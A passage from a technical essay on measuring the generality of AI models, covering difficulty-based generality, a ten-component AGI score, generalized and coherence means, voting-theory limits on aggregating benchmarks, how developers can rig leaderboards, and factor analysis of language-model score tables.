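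The invented systems P and Q from earlier illustrate the method. P's levels were 9, 9 and 8 in three subjects and 1 in both law and image puzzles, while Q's level was 5 in all five. Suppose each subject has the same number of tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10, and each system solves every task up to its level in that subject and none above it. Suppose we then pool all the tasks without their subject labels and sort them only by difficulty.

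Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that a system solves. For Q, this is 1 up to difficulty 5 and 0 after that. For P, it is 1 up to difficulty 1, then 3/5 up to 8, then 2/5 up to 9, then 0. Capability is the area under this curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

P's capability is 1 + 4.2 + 0.4 = 5.6, and Q's is 5. The next step measures how far the successes extend into the hard tasks:

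$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

For a given capability, $M$ is smallest when an agent solves all the easiest tasks first, and in that case $2M = \Psi^2$. The spread $S$ measures the excess over this minimum, and generality $\Gamma$ is its reciprocal:

$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

| System | Median level | Capability | $M$ | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
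| P | 8 | 5.6 | 22.8 | 3.8 | 0.27 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |

P is slightly more capable than the other system but far less general, which matches their profiles. In this simple case, the spread equals the standard deviation of each system's five levels, even though the calculation doesn't use the subject labels.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to real results, including a test in which 48 humans and 12 computer programs completed series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions were very capable but less general than most of the humans. They solved some difficult series that followed that pattern but failed simple series that followed other patterns.

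They also gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 people. No single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance, yet some participants were very general. A general factor describes how scores vary across a population, so it can be weak even when some individuals are general. More importantly for AI benchmarks, strong correlations across many models do not show that any one model is general.

The measure has two weaknesses as a definition of diversity. The first is that it still depends on which tasks are in the pile, even though it doesn't use subject labels. If the tester had left out law and image puzzles, P's levels would have been 9, 9 and 8, its spread would have fallen to 0.5 and its generality would have risen to 2.1. The measure can detect a weakness without a label for it, but only if the pile includes tasks that expose it.

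The method also needs a measure of difficulty, and different measures can give different results. Among 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the most capable was a neural network under one measure and a linear method under another, and the most general program changed too. Testers can sometimes judge difficulty from the task itself, such as by the size of a maze. Otherwise they may have to infer it from how many other agents succeed, although the method was meant to avoid depending on other agents. The problem is worse for language models because tasks that are hard for people are often easy for a model, and vice versa, so a model could look general on a machine's scale of difficulty but erratic on a human one.

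### A list of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". Its list of abilities is adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from factor analysis of human test scores. The list has ten components, each worth 10 percentage points.

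| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage (learning and keeping new information) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recalling facts without inventing them) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
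| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | **27** | **57** |

Each component consists of narrower abilities that are scored separately. For example, GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction but none for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. The definition specifies kinds of task and gives examples but doesn't require a particular dataset, so evaluators can use the best tests available and replace any that leak into training data. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so its score should not be used to judge what AI can do in late 2026.

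This is the most concrete of the definitions of "everything". A tester can use it to see that a collection of benchmarks has no test of long-term memory, which a general call for diversity would not reveal. It also takes human abilities as the standard, an approach Legg and Hutter had objected to because ordinary intelligence tests cover only the abilities we consider important in humans. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably accept this limitation, since they set out to define human-level AI. They leave out physical skills and concede that their examples are specific to English and that other weights could be reasonable.

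An ability's weight in the combined score depends partly on how abilities are divided into components. Three of the ten components concern memory, so memory makes up 30% of the score. If those three were a single component, GPT-5's average would rise from 57% to 65% without any change in GPT-5 itself. The median of its component scores, each expressed as a percentage of full marks, would rise from 50% to 65%. Splitting an ability in two gives it extra weight, just as adding a near-duplicate benchmark does.

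### Strengths that hide failures

Adding up the ten components lets a strength in one make up for a failure in another, a property called compensability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, a condition they compare to amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the total as well. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are a system's component scores, their generalised mean is

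$$A_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent $p$ controls how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At $p = 1$, the combined score is the ordinary mean. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the combined score approaches the lowest score.

For a system with scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary mean is 50, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{90 \times 10} = 30$, and the harmonic mean is 18. A system with scores of 50 and 50 gets 50 on all three means. Fourati averages the generalized mean $A_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 and calls the result a measure of coherence.

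| Model | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0$ | $p = -0.5$ | $p = -1$ | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's ordinary mean is 58 here because Fourati used a slightly higher figure than the current 57. The coherence measure puts GPT-5 about a quarter of the way to AGI, compared with more than halfway by the ordinary mean.

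However, the exact figures are not very reliable. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, and a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. GPT-5's mean comes out as 16 only because Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. With the current component scores, the same calculation gives a geometric mean of about 15 and a coherence score of about 23. If zeros were replaced with 1% instead, those figures would be about 39 and 36. This choice changes the coherence score by half, even though no test can distinguish an ability of one millionth from an ability of 1%.

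Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles on which versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18%. This is weak support, because a model's score on ARC-AGI-2 depends on how hard the benchmark's makers made the puzzles, so there is no reason to expect it to match a percentage of AGI.

The same method can combine ordinary benchmarks. Fourati applied it to 17 benchmarks from Google's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, a late-2025 model, and got a coherence score of 67%. The 17 scores also show how the median behaves on a real set of diverse benchmarks.

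| Model | Median | Mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 | 72 | 61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70 | 58 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 57 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 55 | 7 |

GPT-5.1 trails Gemini 3 Pro by about 7 points on the median and 14 on the mean. One reason the gap is larger on the mean is a benchmark of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 72.7%. That difference matters to someone who wants a model to operate their computer, but it barely affects the median.

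But the harmonic mean has the opposite fault. GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% on a set of very hard problems from mathematics contests, and that one result largely determines its harmonic mean, which would rise from 11 to 16 if the score were 2.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as badly on the same problems, yet all three models scored at least 87% on another mathematics competition. The low scores therefore reflect the difficulty of the problems more than a missing ability. A near-zero score on a memory test that most adults would pass is much stronger evidence of a missing ability. Scoring methods that heavily penalize low scores need tests of comparable difficulty even more than the arithmetic mean does.

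Whether a strength should compensate for a weakness also depends on the task. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers give a model a very long text to read at the start of a task because it cannot store memories, and connect it to a search engine because it cannot recall facts reliably. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality, and argue that long texts are not enough for projects lasting days or weeks. But for a task that takes an hour, a long text may be enough. In that case, the strength does make up for the weakness, and a scoring rule that doesn't let it do so understates what the system can do.

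### Why no fixed list is enough

All of these lists and formulas try to settle which tasks count. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no finite set of tasks can represent general ability. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book about the Sesame Street character Grover, which supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms are arbitrary categories, and the last door, marked "everything else", leads outside. They think influential benchmarks such as ImageNet, for recognising images, and GLUE, for understanding language, have the same problem, because people built them from particular data for particular purposes and others then treated the scores as progress towards general ability.

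A benchmark can still represent a much larger collection of tasks if someone has defined the collection and sampled from it fairly, as pollsters do with voters. But general intelligence has no comparable list of tasks to sample from. Adding more benchmarks makes the median a more precise measure of performance on the kinds of task that people have chosen to turn into benchmarks, which may differ a lot from the tasks that matter.

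*On the Measure of a Model*, which would replace intelligence with generality as the target, also rejects fixed lists of tasks. It separates the aim of building systems that do many things from the assumptions that some permanent set of tasks captures intelligence and that a hidden property called intelligence explains success on them. In its thought experiment, one engineer assumes that handball and badminton are the sports that matter and builds a robot that excels at both but fails at polo. Another aims for all three sports without needing a theory of "athletic intelligence".

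Evaluators still have to choose tasks even if they drop the idea of a hidden ability. *On the Measure of a Model* defines generality as expected performance over an environment of tasks and calls for a "diverse and representative sample" of those tasks in each evaluation, but it leaves "diverse" undefined.

It also offers a measure of generality based on difficulty, which it presents as following Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but its formula differs from theirs and can give a more capable agent a lower score. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 gets a generality of 0.31, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 10 gets only 0.11. The original formula treats both as perfectly general.

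Developers can also prepare for a fixed list of tasks. Legg and Hutter make the same point about tests of randomness, noting that someone can construct a patterned sequence that passes any given set of them. The forecasting site Metaculus tried to address this problem in a post asking for feedback on a possible annual AGI benchmarking event. The organisers would change the tasks every year and not tell developers in advance what they would be. They hoped to rank systems by generality and learn about the pattern of their strengths and weaknesses.

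Secret, changing tasks would make it much harder to train for the test, and over the years they would cover a wider range than any single list. The organisers would still have to decide what to include, and their choices could become predictable. Changing the tasks every year would also make progress harder to track. If the median rose from 50 to 60, the systems might have improved, or the new tasks might have been easier.

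## Voting theory and the manipulation of leaderboards

After choosing the benchmarks, an evaluator still needs a rule for combining their results. One way to avoid the problem of units is to use only each benchmark's ranking of the models. Each benchmark then works like a voter and each model like a candidate. Mathematicians and economists have studied rules for combining votes since the eighteenth century. Their field, now called social choice theory, covers the contradictions that voting rules can produce and the ways people can rig them.

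A widely used rule of this kind is mean win rate, which is the share of rival models that a model beats on each benchmark, averaged over all benchmarks. When there are no ties, this gives the same order as the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda described in 1781. In a Borda count with $n$ models, the best model on a benchmark gets $n-1$ points, the next gets $n-2$, and so on down to zero. HELM, a large collection of language-model tests from Stanford, initially used mean win rate because its tests report different kinds of score that are hard to average.

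### A third model that reverses the order of two others

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule based only on rankings has some serious flaw. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem for AI. With three or more models, no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking from any possible combination of benchmark rankings.
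- If every benchmark places one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the benchmarks order those two.
- No single benchmark always determines the result.

Mean win rate fails the condition about pairs of models. The scores below are invented.

| Benchmark | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80 | 75 | 50 |
| Coding | 70 | 66 | 40 |
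| Science | 75 | 72 | 55 |
| Law | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Image puzzles | 40 | 62 | 45 |
| **Mean** | **63** | **67** | **49** |
| **Median** | **70** | **66** | **50** |

When only X and Y are compared, X wins on three of the five benchmarks, so its mean win rate is 60% and Y's is 40%. Adding Z gives each model ten comparisons. X wins six of them and stays at 60%. Y beats Z on all five benchmarks and beats X on two, so Y rises to 70% and takes first place, even though neither X's nor Y's benchmark scores have changed.

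The reversal happens because mean win rate uses the number of models between two rivals as a stand-in for the gap between them. Z falls between Y and X in law and image puzzles, so X's losses there now count for more. That is arguably an improvement here, since X is far behind on image puzzles. But the result depends on which other models are on the list, and a developer can add to the list by releasing more models.

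Such reversals are common in real data. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked 15 language models on high school world history by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity. They then added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead of it. The researchers found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects they examined.

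A simple majority vote on each pair of models avoids this problem, because a third model can't affect the vote between two others. However, the results can form a cycle, so that no ranking agrees with all of them. On formal logic, with the same three measures as voters, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 by two votes to one, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 by two to one, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 by two to one.

### Why means and medians escape the theorem

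Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that discard the sizes of the scores. A model's mean or median depends only on its own scores, so under either rule, adding another model to the table can't change the order of two models already in it.

The drawback is that the scores need comparable units. In the table, Y has the higher mean because of its 22-point lead on image puzzles; without that benchmark, X would be slightly ahead. Whether 22 points on image puzzles should outweigh smaller leads in mathematics, coding and science depends on what a point means on each test. Zhang and Hardt compare a benchmark whose scores vary much more than those of the others to a dictator, because it can determine the average almost by itself.

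The median is also affected by differences in difficulty that cancel out in the mean. Suppose the law examiners become more lenient and give every model 20 extra points. The ranking in law stays the same, but Y's median rises from 66 to 72 while X's stays at 70, so Y overtakes X. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to medians, but a change in grading can reverse the order of two models' medians even when neither model has changed.

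### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt wanted to know how much this kind of instability matters in practice, and whether diverse benchmarks have more of it. They defined diversity as disagreement between the rankings that different tasks produce. With $n$ tasks and $m$ models, add up each model's ranks over all the tasks, and let $\Sigma$ be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

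$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{12\,\Sigma}{n^2(m^3 - m)}$$

The diversity is 0 when every task ranks the models identically and close to 1 when the rankings are unrelated. In the invented table, the rank totals are 9 for X, 8 for Y and 13 for Z, so $\Sigma = 14$ and the diversity is 0.72.

They measured sensitivity as the largest disruption they could cause with changes that should be irrelevant. For leaderboards that average scores, they simulated replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. On average, this moves every model's score on that task closer to the score for guessing but keeps the models in the same order, so it amounts to giving the task less weight. They searched for the amount of noise for each task that would most change the overall ranking. For leaderboards that use mean win rate, they started with the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker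 models that, when added, would most change the order of that top fifth.

They tested seven collections of tasks that use averages and eleven that use win rates, covering language, code, image recognition and image generation. They also built two artificial extremes, one with a single task copied 100 times and the other with random scores. Three of the language collections show the pattern.

| Collection | Tasks | Models | Diversity | Share of model pairs reversed | Largest move by one model |
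|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 33% of the list |
| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 72% of the list |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 86% of the list |

Zhang and Hardt found that more diverse leaderboards were also more sensitive. Among leaderboards that use averages, the correlation was 0.96 when they measured sensitivity by reversed pairs and 0.77 when they measured it by the largest move. Among those that use win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. Every real collection was roughly on a line between the two artificial extremes or had a worse trade-off, and they found none that was both diverse and stable.

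These are worst cases, found by a search that could replace about 99% of the answers on a task. Ordinary errors would do much less damage. But even when Zhang and Hardt kept at least half of the answers, they could reverse 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and move one model 45% of the way through the list. They included only that leaderboard's top 100 models, which may have made it look more diverse, since small errors can reorder models of similar strength. They also didn't test medians. The example of the lenient law examiners suggests that medians would be vulnerable too, but it doesn't show how vulnerable.

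The trade-off arises because the more the tasks disagree about how to rank the models, the more the overall ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted. Zhang and Hardt measure diversity by this disagreement, but the median proposal needs tests that differ in content and whose results mostly reflect one ability. Such tests would tend to agree about which models are better, so they would have low diversity by Zhang and Hardt's measure. Tests that produced only random numbers would have the highest diversity, even though their median would not measure any ability.

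### When the benchmarks agree enough

Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of rankings could occur. *Beyond Arrow* drops this assumption and looks for patterns under which majority voting meets all the other conditions. One is single-peakedness, in which the models can be arranged along a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each voter has a favourite point and likes models less the further they are from it. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then always gives a consistent ranking. Another sufficient pattern is near-unanimity, in which any two voters disagree about at most one pair of models.

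Gordienko and colleagues checked for these patterns in HELM's results on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects. They tried many combinations of models as candidates and measures as voters, which gave 198,702 small elections. Majority voting produced a consistent ranking in 94% of them, compared with 67% when the rankings were random. The result was always consistent when the voters were three measures of accuracy, but 81% of the time when they were one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

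The voters in these elections were ways of scoring the same answers, not separate benchmarks, so the 94% can't be assumed to hold for a vote between law exams and image puzzles. The researchers also examined 80 datasets from OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning experiments. Only four fitted one of the patterns, although 40 still gave a consistent ranking. On another 21, one model beat every other, but some of the remaining models beat each other in a cycle.

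A consistent ranking also doesn't require a common ability. When three versions of GPT answered questions about human aging, one was the most accurate, one the fastest and one the briefest. The rankings were single-peaked, so the majority vote was consistent. The winning model was a sensible compromise between competing goals, though it was neither the fastest nor the most accurate, and the vote gave no evidence that the three measures had one quality in common.

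Evaluators can also give up on a complete ranking and leave some pairs unranked when the evidence conflicts, as *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) does for optimisation algorithms. In the invented table, Y and Z are the only pair that all five benchmarks rank in the same order, with Y ahead. This is much less than a leaderboard normally offers, but it doesn't depend on the weights, the units or the other models on the list.

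### How many tasks a developer must train on

A common argument for diverse benchmarks is that they are hard to game. A developer can train a model for one test, but preparing it for fifty very different ones should be difficult without making it better in general. Gordienko and colleagues make part of this claim precise in their study of rigging by asking how few tasks a developer would have to train a given model on to put it first or tied for first.

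They assume that training on a task can raise the model's score on that task as high as 100% without changing its other scores, and that rival models stay the same.

For the median, the count follows from a short argument. Let $m$ be the number of tasks, and let $\tau$ be the highest median among the rivals. If $m$ is odd, the model's median reaches $\tau$ when at least $(m+1)/2$ of its scores do. If $m$ is even, Gordienko and colleagues use the upper of the two middle scores, so $m/2$ scores are enough. Call the required number $r$. If $N$ of the model's scores already reach $\tau$, the developer has to train on

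$$k_{\text{median}} = \max(0,\; r - N)$$

further tasks, provided that training can raise enough scores to $\tau$. How far the other scores are below $\tau$ makes no difference.

In the invented table, X has the highest median, 70, and a model needs three scores of at least 70 to match it. Y already has two, in mathematics and science, so raising its coding score from 66 to 70 would be enough. Z has none, so its developer would have to raise three scores.

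With the mean, the developer instead starts with the tasks on which the model has the most room to improve and continues until the total gain makes up the deficit. X's total over the five benchmarks is 20 points lower than Y's, and X could gain all 20 on image puzzles.

Mean win rate is harder to rig because a model's win rate on any one task cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the leader beats 95% of the other models on each of 24 tasks, and the developer's model beats 50%. If training raises the developer's model to 100% on $k$ tasks, its mean win rate is $(k + 0.5(24-k))/24$. This reaches 0.95 only when $k$ is at least 22, so the developer has to train the model for almost every task.

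Gordienko and colleagues computed the counts for two real sets of scores: those of 4,507 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on the 24 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, and those of 22 models on the 57 subjects in MMLU. They treated each model in turn as the one to promote, and "typical" below means the median over these models.

| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard, typical model | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter | MMLU, typical model | MMLU, top quarter |
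|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13 | 9 | 16 | 6.5 |
| Median | 12 | 10 | 23 | 9.5 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 12 | 29 | 18 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 18 | 44.5 | 21 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, 12 is also the largest count the formula can give for the median. At least half of the models therefore did not reach the best rival's median on any task, yet their developers could still put them in first place by training on half of the tasks. On MMLU, the largest possible count is 29, and the typical model's count is 23.

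The figures for strong models matter more, because their developers have a realistic chance of reaching the top. For the best quarter of models on MMLU, training on nine or ten of the 57 subjects is typically enough to reach the top when models are ranked by median. The median is harder to rig than the mean in both top groups, but much easier to rig than mean win rate.

The formula for the median does not depend on how diverse the tasks are. A developer can raise the median while ignoring about half of the tasks, however varied they are, and a model rigged this way may end up as uneven as the models described earlier.

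### Side effects of training on a task

Training could raise or lower scores on the other tasks, rather than leave them unchanged as assumed. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that training on leaked test data may make a model worse at other tasks. If models are ranked by their mean score, the developer would have to make up for every point lost, so the true counts would be higher.

The median gives much less protection. Once 12 of the 24 scores on BIG-Bench Hard reach $\tau$, the other 12 could fall to zero without affecting the result. Damage matters only if it lowers scores the developer was relying on. If three scores were already high enough, the developer would need to train on nine other tasks, and might have to train on those three as well if their scores fell. That is still at most 12 tasks, as long as the model could learn all 12 without forgetting any.

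Training can also improve performance on tasks the developer didn't choose. If the 24 tasks fell into eight groups of three, and training on one task in a group raised all three scores enough, then four training sets would achieve what otherwise takes 12. Diversity helps here, because spillovers should be smaller between tests with little in common, but different subject matter isn't enough. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) describes how developers can choose training data that matches a benchmark's format and scoring method without using any of its questions. Bean and colleagues found that most benchmarks rely at least partly on exact matching, so practice in producing the expected form of answer could raise scores in both law and mathematics.

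Making a model better in general would also produce spillovers, so neither the count nor the median shows whether gains on 12 tests came from a trick or a real improvement.

Chen and colleagues drop the assumption that a developer's rivals do not respond. In their game, each model has an underlying quality that only the developers know, and each developer decides how much to spend on preparing for the benchmark. A better rank earns a larger reward, and the developer's payoff is that reward minus what it spent. They prove that under current testing practices this game generally has no stable outcome.

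When two developers compete for first place on a leaderboard, the weaker one spends just enough to overtake, and the stronger one spends just enough to get back in front. Eventually overtaking again would cost the weaker developer more than first place is worth, so it stops spending. The stronger developer can then save money by cutting back as well, which gives the weaker one a reason to start again.

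Chen and colleagues also prove that when a stable outcome exists, it ranks the models by their underlying quality. This is only partly reassuring, because they assume that a single number describes each model's quality on the benchmark.

### Other ways to rig a ranking

Mean win rate is the hardest of these rules to rig by training, but developers can manipulate rankings in other ways. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines rankings based on human preferences, such as those of LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. These rankings usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and shares known weaknesses with the Borda count. The researchers simulated three tactics using LMArena's data, but did not try them on the live rankings: voting strategically, choosing strategically which models to enter, and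 choosing prompts strategically. All three moved models substantially in the rankings and took few resources.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* documents a simpler method on the same website, then called Chatbot Arena. One company privately tested 27 variants of a model before releasing one that ranked second. If 27 variants are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance, the highest score will average about two standard deviations too high. The company doesn't need to train on anything to get this advantage.

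Evaluators could respond by keeping their list of tasks secret and drawing from it at random. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse published and secret lists as a game between an evaluator and a developer. They prove that if the published list leaves out some tasks that matter to society, no scoring formula can guarantee that the developer will build the model that serves society best. This is a worst-case result, so a published list might still work well if training for it happened to improve everything else.

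With a single task drawn at random from a secret collection, the developer's best strategy is to prepare for everything it thinks might come up. A well-informed developer may then work on tasks that the evaluator has never heard of. The weakness is that each round reveals some of the collection. In the model of Truong and colleagues, the bound on the resulting loss grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\text{tasks revealed so far}}{\text{tasks revealed so far} + \text{tasks that exist}}$$

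If 1,000 tasks exist and each round reveals 50, this fraction is about 0.05 after one round and 0.5 after 20. Using fewer tasks per round reveals them more slowly but makes each score less precise. Truong and colleagues conclude that fresh questions of the same kinds aren't enough in the long run, and that evaluators have to keep adding kinds of task they had missed. An annual test like the one Metaculus proposed would also need to keep adding such tasks.

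### What first place leaves open

Voting theory was designed for elections, where there is usually no correct result apart from what the voters want. The median proposal instead assumes that each model has a true level of general ability and that benchmarks provide evidence of it. Even a fair voting rule can give the wrong answer if most of the benchmarks are biased in the same direction. Voting theory can identify rankings that change for irrelevant reasons, but it can't show whether a stable ranking reflects general ability.

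In the data on both BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, one model beat each rival on more than half of the tasks. That is stronger evidence of breadth than a high median. But the tasks it won may differ from rival to rival, and it could be very weak on the same few tasks in every comparison.

Two models can tie for first place even when each specialises completely in a different skill. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) gives an example with two developers and two equally weighted skills. Each developer is better at producing a different skill and does best by investing only in that one. Under the paper's formula for the chance of winning, each model wins two-thirds of the comparisons in its own speciality and one-third in the other. Both therefore have a win rate of exactly 50%, the same as two identical all-rounders would have.

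Raman and colleagues find a milder version of this in data from LMArena and from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Developers improved most in the categories where they trailed their competitors, and the top of the ranking became more crowded. Yet developers kept advantages in particular categories, and users spread their work over a wider range of models.

When the leading models are that close, the top-ranked model may not be the best even on the test itself. *The Leaderboard Lottery* simulated leaderboards with data calibrated to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and repeatedly resampled the prompts. The reported winner was the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. The researchers recommend publishing a set of plausible winners that includes the best model at least 95% of the time.

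## Statistical studies of language-model score tables

Leaderboards use a score table to compare models, but researchers compare its benchmarks to find out whether a common ability lies behind the scores. If models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the others, the table has a positive manifold, like Spearman's table of schoolboys' scores. Researchers can then use two statistical methods to measure how much of the variation follows a single pattern.

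### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts by standardising each benchmark. The analyst subtracts the models' average score on that benchmark and divides by the standard deviation, so every benchmark has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With $K$ benchmarks, the total variance is $K$.

The next step is to find the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always produce a larger variance. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is its eigenvalue. The second component is the sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until $K$ components account for all the variance. Epoch AI's "Claudiness" is an example of a second component.

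Suppose every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation $r$. No benchmark deserves more weight than another, so each gets $1/\sqrt{K}$. The variance of the sum then has $K$ terms equal to 1 and $K(K-1)$ terms equal to $r$, all divided by $K$, which comes to $1 + (K-1)r$. As a share of the total, that is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}$$

Three tests that all correlate at 0.8 give (1 + 1.6)/3, or 87%.

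The share of variance explained by the first component depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component explains 67% of the variance with three tests but only 54% with twelve. Even with three uncorrelated tests, it would explain 33%. Correlations of the same size therefore look more impressive in a study of four or five benchmarks than in a study with a longer list.

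Real correlations differ from pair to pair, so putting their average into the formula gives a minimum for the first component, because the best weights can't do worse than equal weights. This minimum is useful for comparing studies that used different methods.

### Factor analysis

PCA only redescribes the scores, accidents included. Factor analysis begins with an assumption about where they came from, which is the earlier equation in standardised units:

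$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + u_{ij}$$

If the specific parts $u_{ij}$ are unrelated to one another and to $g$, the correlation between benchmarks $j$ and $k$ should be $\lambda_j \lambda_k$. The analyst looks for the loadings whose products best match the observed correlations.

For three tests correlated at 0.8, each test's loading on the common factor is $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$. The factor explains 80% of the variance, and the other 20% is specific to single tests. PCA gave 87% for the same table because its first component also includes some of this test-specific variance. With three unrelated tests, the first component still explains 33% of the variance, while the common factor explains none. Kearns objects to PCA on these grounds, arguing that it makes no allowance for measurement error, so the "capabilities" it extracts fit the particular benchmarks too closely.

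If one factor leaves large discrepancies, the analyst can add more. The correlations alone no longer determine the loadings, because the analyst can rotate the factors, replacing them with new combinations that reproduce the correlations equally well. Analysts usually choose a rotation in which each test loads mainly on one factor. That makes the factors easier to name, but it also divides any general pattern among them. A table with one dominant component can therefore yield three moderate, correlated factors.

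### How many factors to keep

Any table of scores, even a random one, has a largest component. Parallel analysis is a common way to allow for this. The analyst generates many random tables with the same number of models and benchmarks, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding eigenvalue in 95% of the random tables.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied it to scores that the company Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. The data covered 421 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, and 96 of them had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu kept one factor because the first eigenvalue (9.53) exceeded its random threshold (1.79), while the second (0.91) was below its threshold (1.57).

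Parallel analysis can return "one factor" even when the remaining variance has useful structure. The first factor only had to exceed pure noise. The eigenvalues add up to 12 and the first is 9.53, so the other eleven share 2.47. A second factor would have needed nearly two-thirds of that to be retained.

Zhu tested whether three factors predict benchmark scores better than a plain average does. Four of the twelve benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or long tasks with software tools. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted it from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small but reliable with linear prediction methods, which worked best. With methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better than the three factors.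 Three factors also predicted most of the non-economic benchmarks better, which suggests that a single number captures most of the differences between models in this table but misses a little about nearly every benchmark.

### Weak and strong models in one table

The correlations also depend heavily on which models are in the table. Suppose half the models are weak and average 30 on each of two benchmarks, and the other half are strong and average 80. Within each half, the scores have a standard deviation of 5 and the two benchmarks are completely unrelated. The gap between the halves adds $25^2 = 625$ to the variance of each benchmark and the same amount to their covariance, so the correlation over all the models is

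$$r = \frac{625}{625 + 25} \approx 0.96$$

With five such benchmarks, the first component would account for 97% of the variance, even though scores on one benchmark don't predict scores on another among models of similar strength. If the correlation within each half were −0.5, so that models better at one skill tended to be worse at the other, the overall correlation would still be 0.94. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 18, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age.

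The 0.96 reflects a real gap between the two groups, since the strong models in this example are better at everything than the weak ones. But it doesn't help a buyer choose among the strong models. Real tables often include models that differ enormously in size, and Kearns argues that the dominant factor on one public leaderboard is largely a proxy for size.

### Three factors in 29 early models

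Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models, mostly from 2020 to 2022, on 27 tasks from HELM. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Using the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, they chose three factors. They interpreted these as comprehension (33% of the variance after rotation), core language modelling, or the ability to predict the next word of ordinary text (31%), and reasoning (17%). Correlations between the factors were as high as 0.51.

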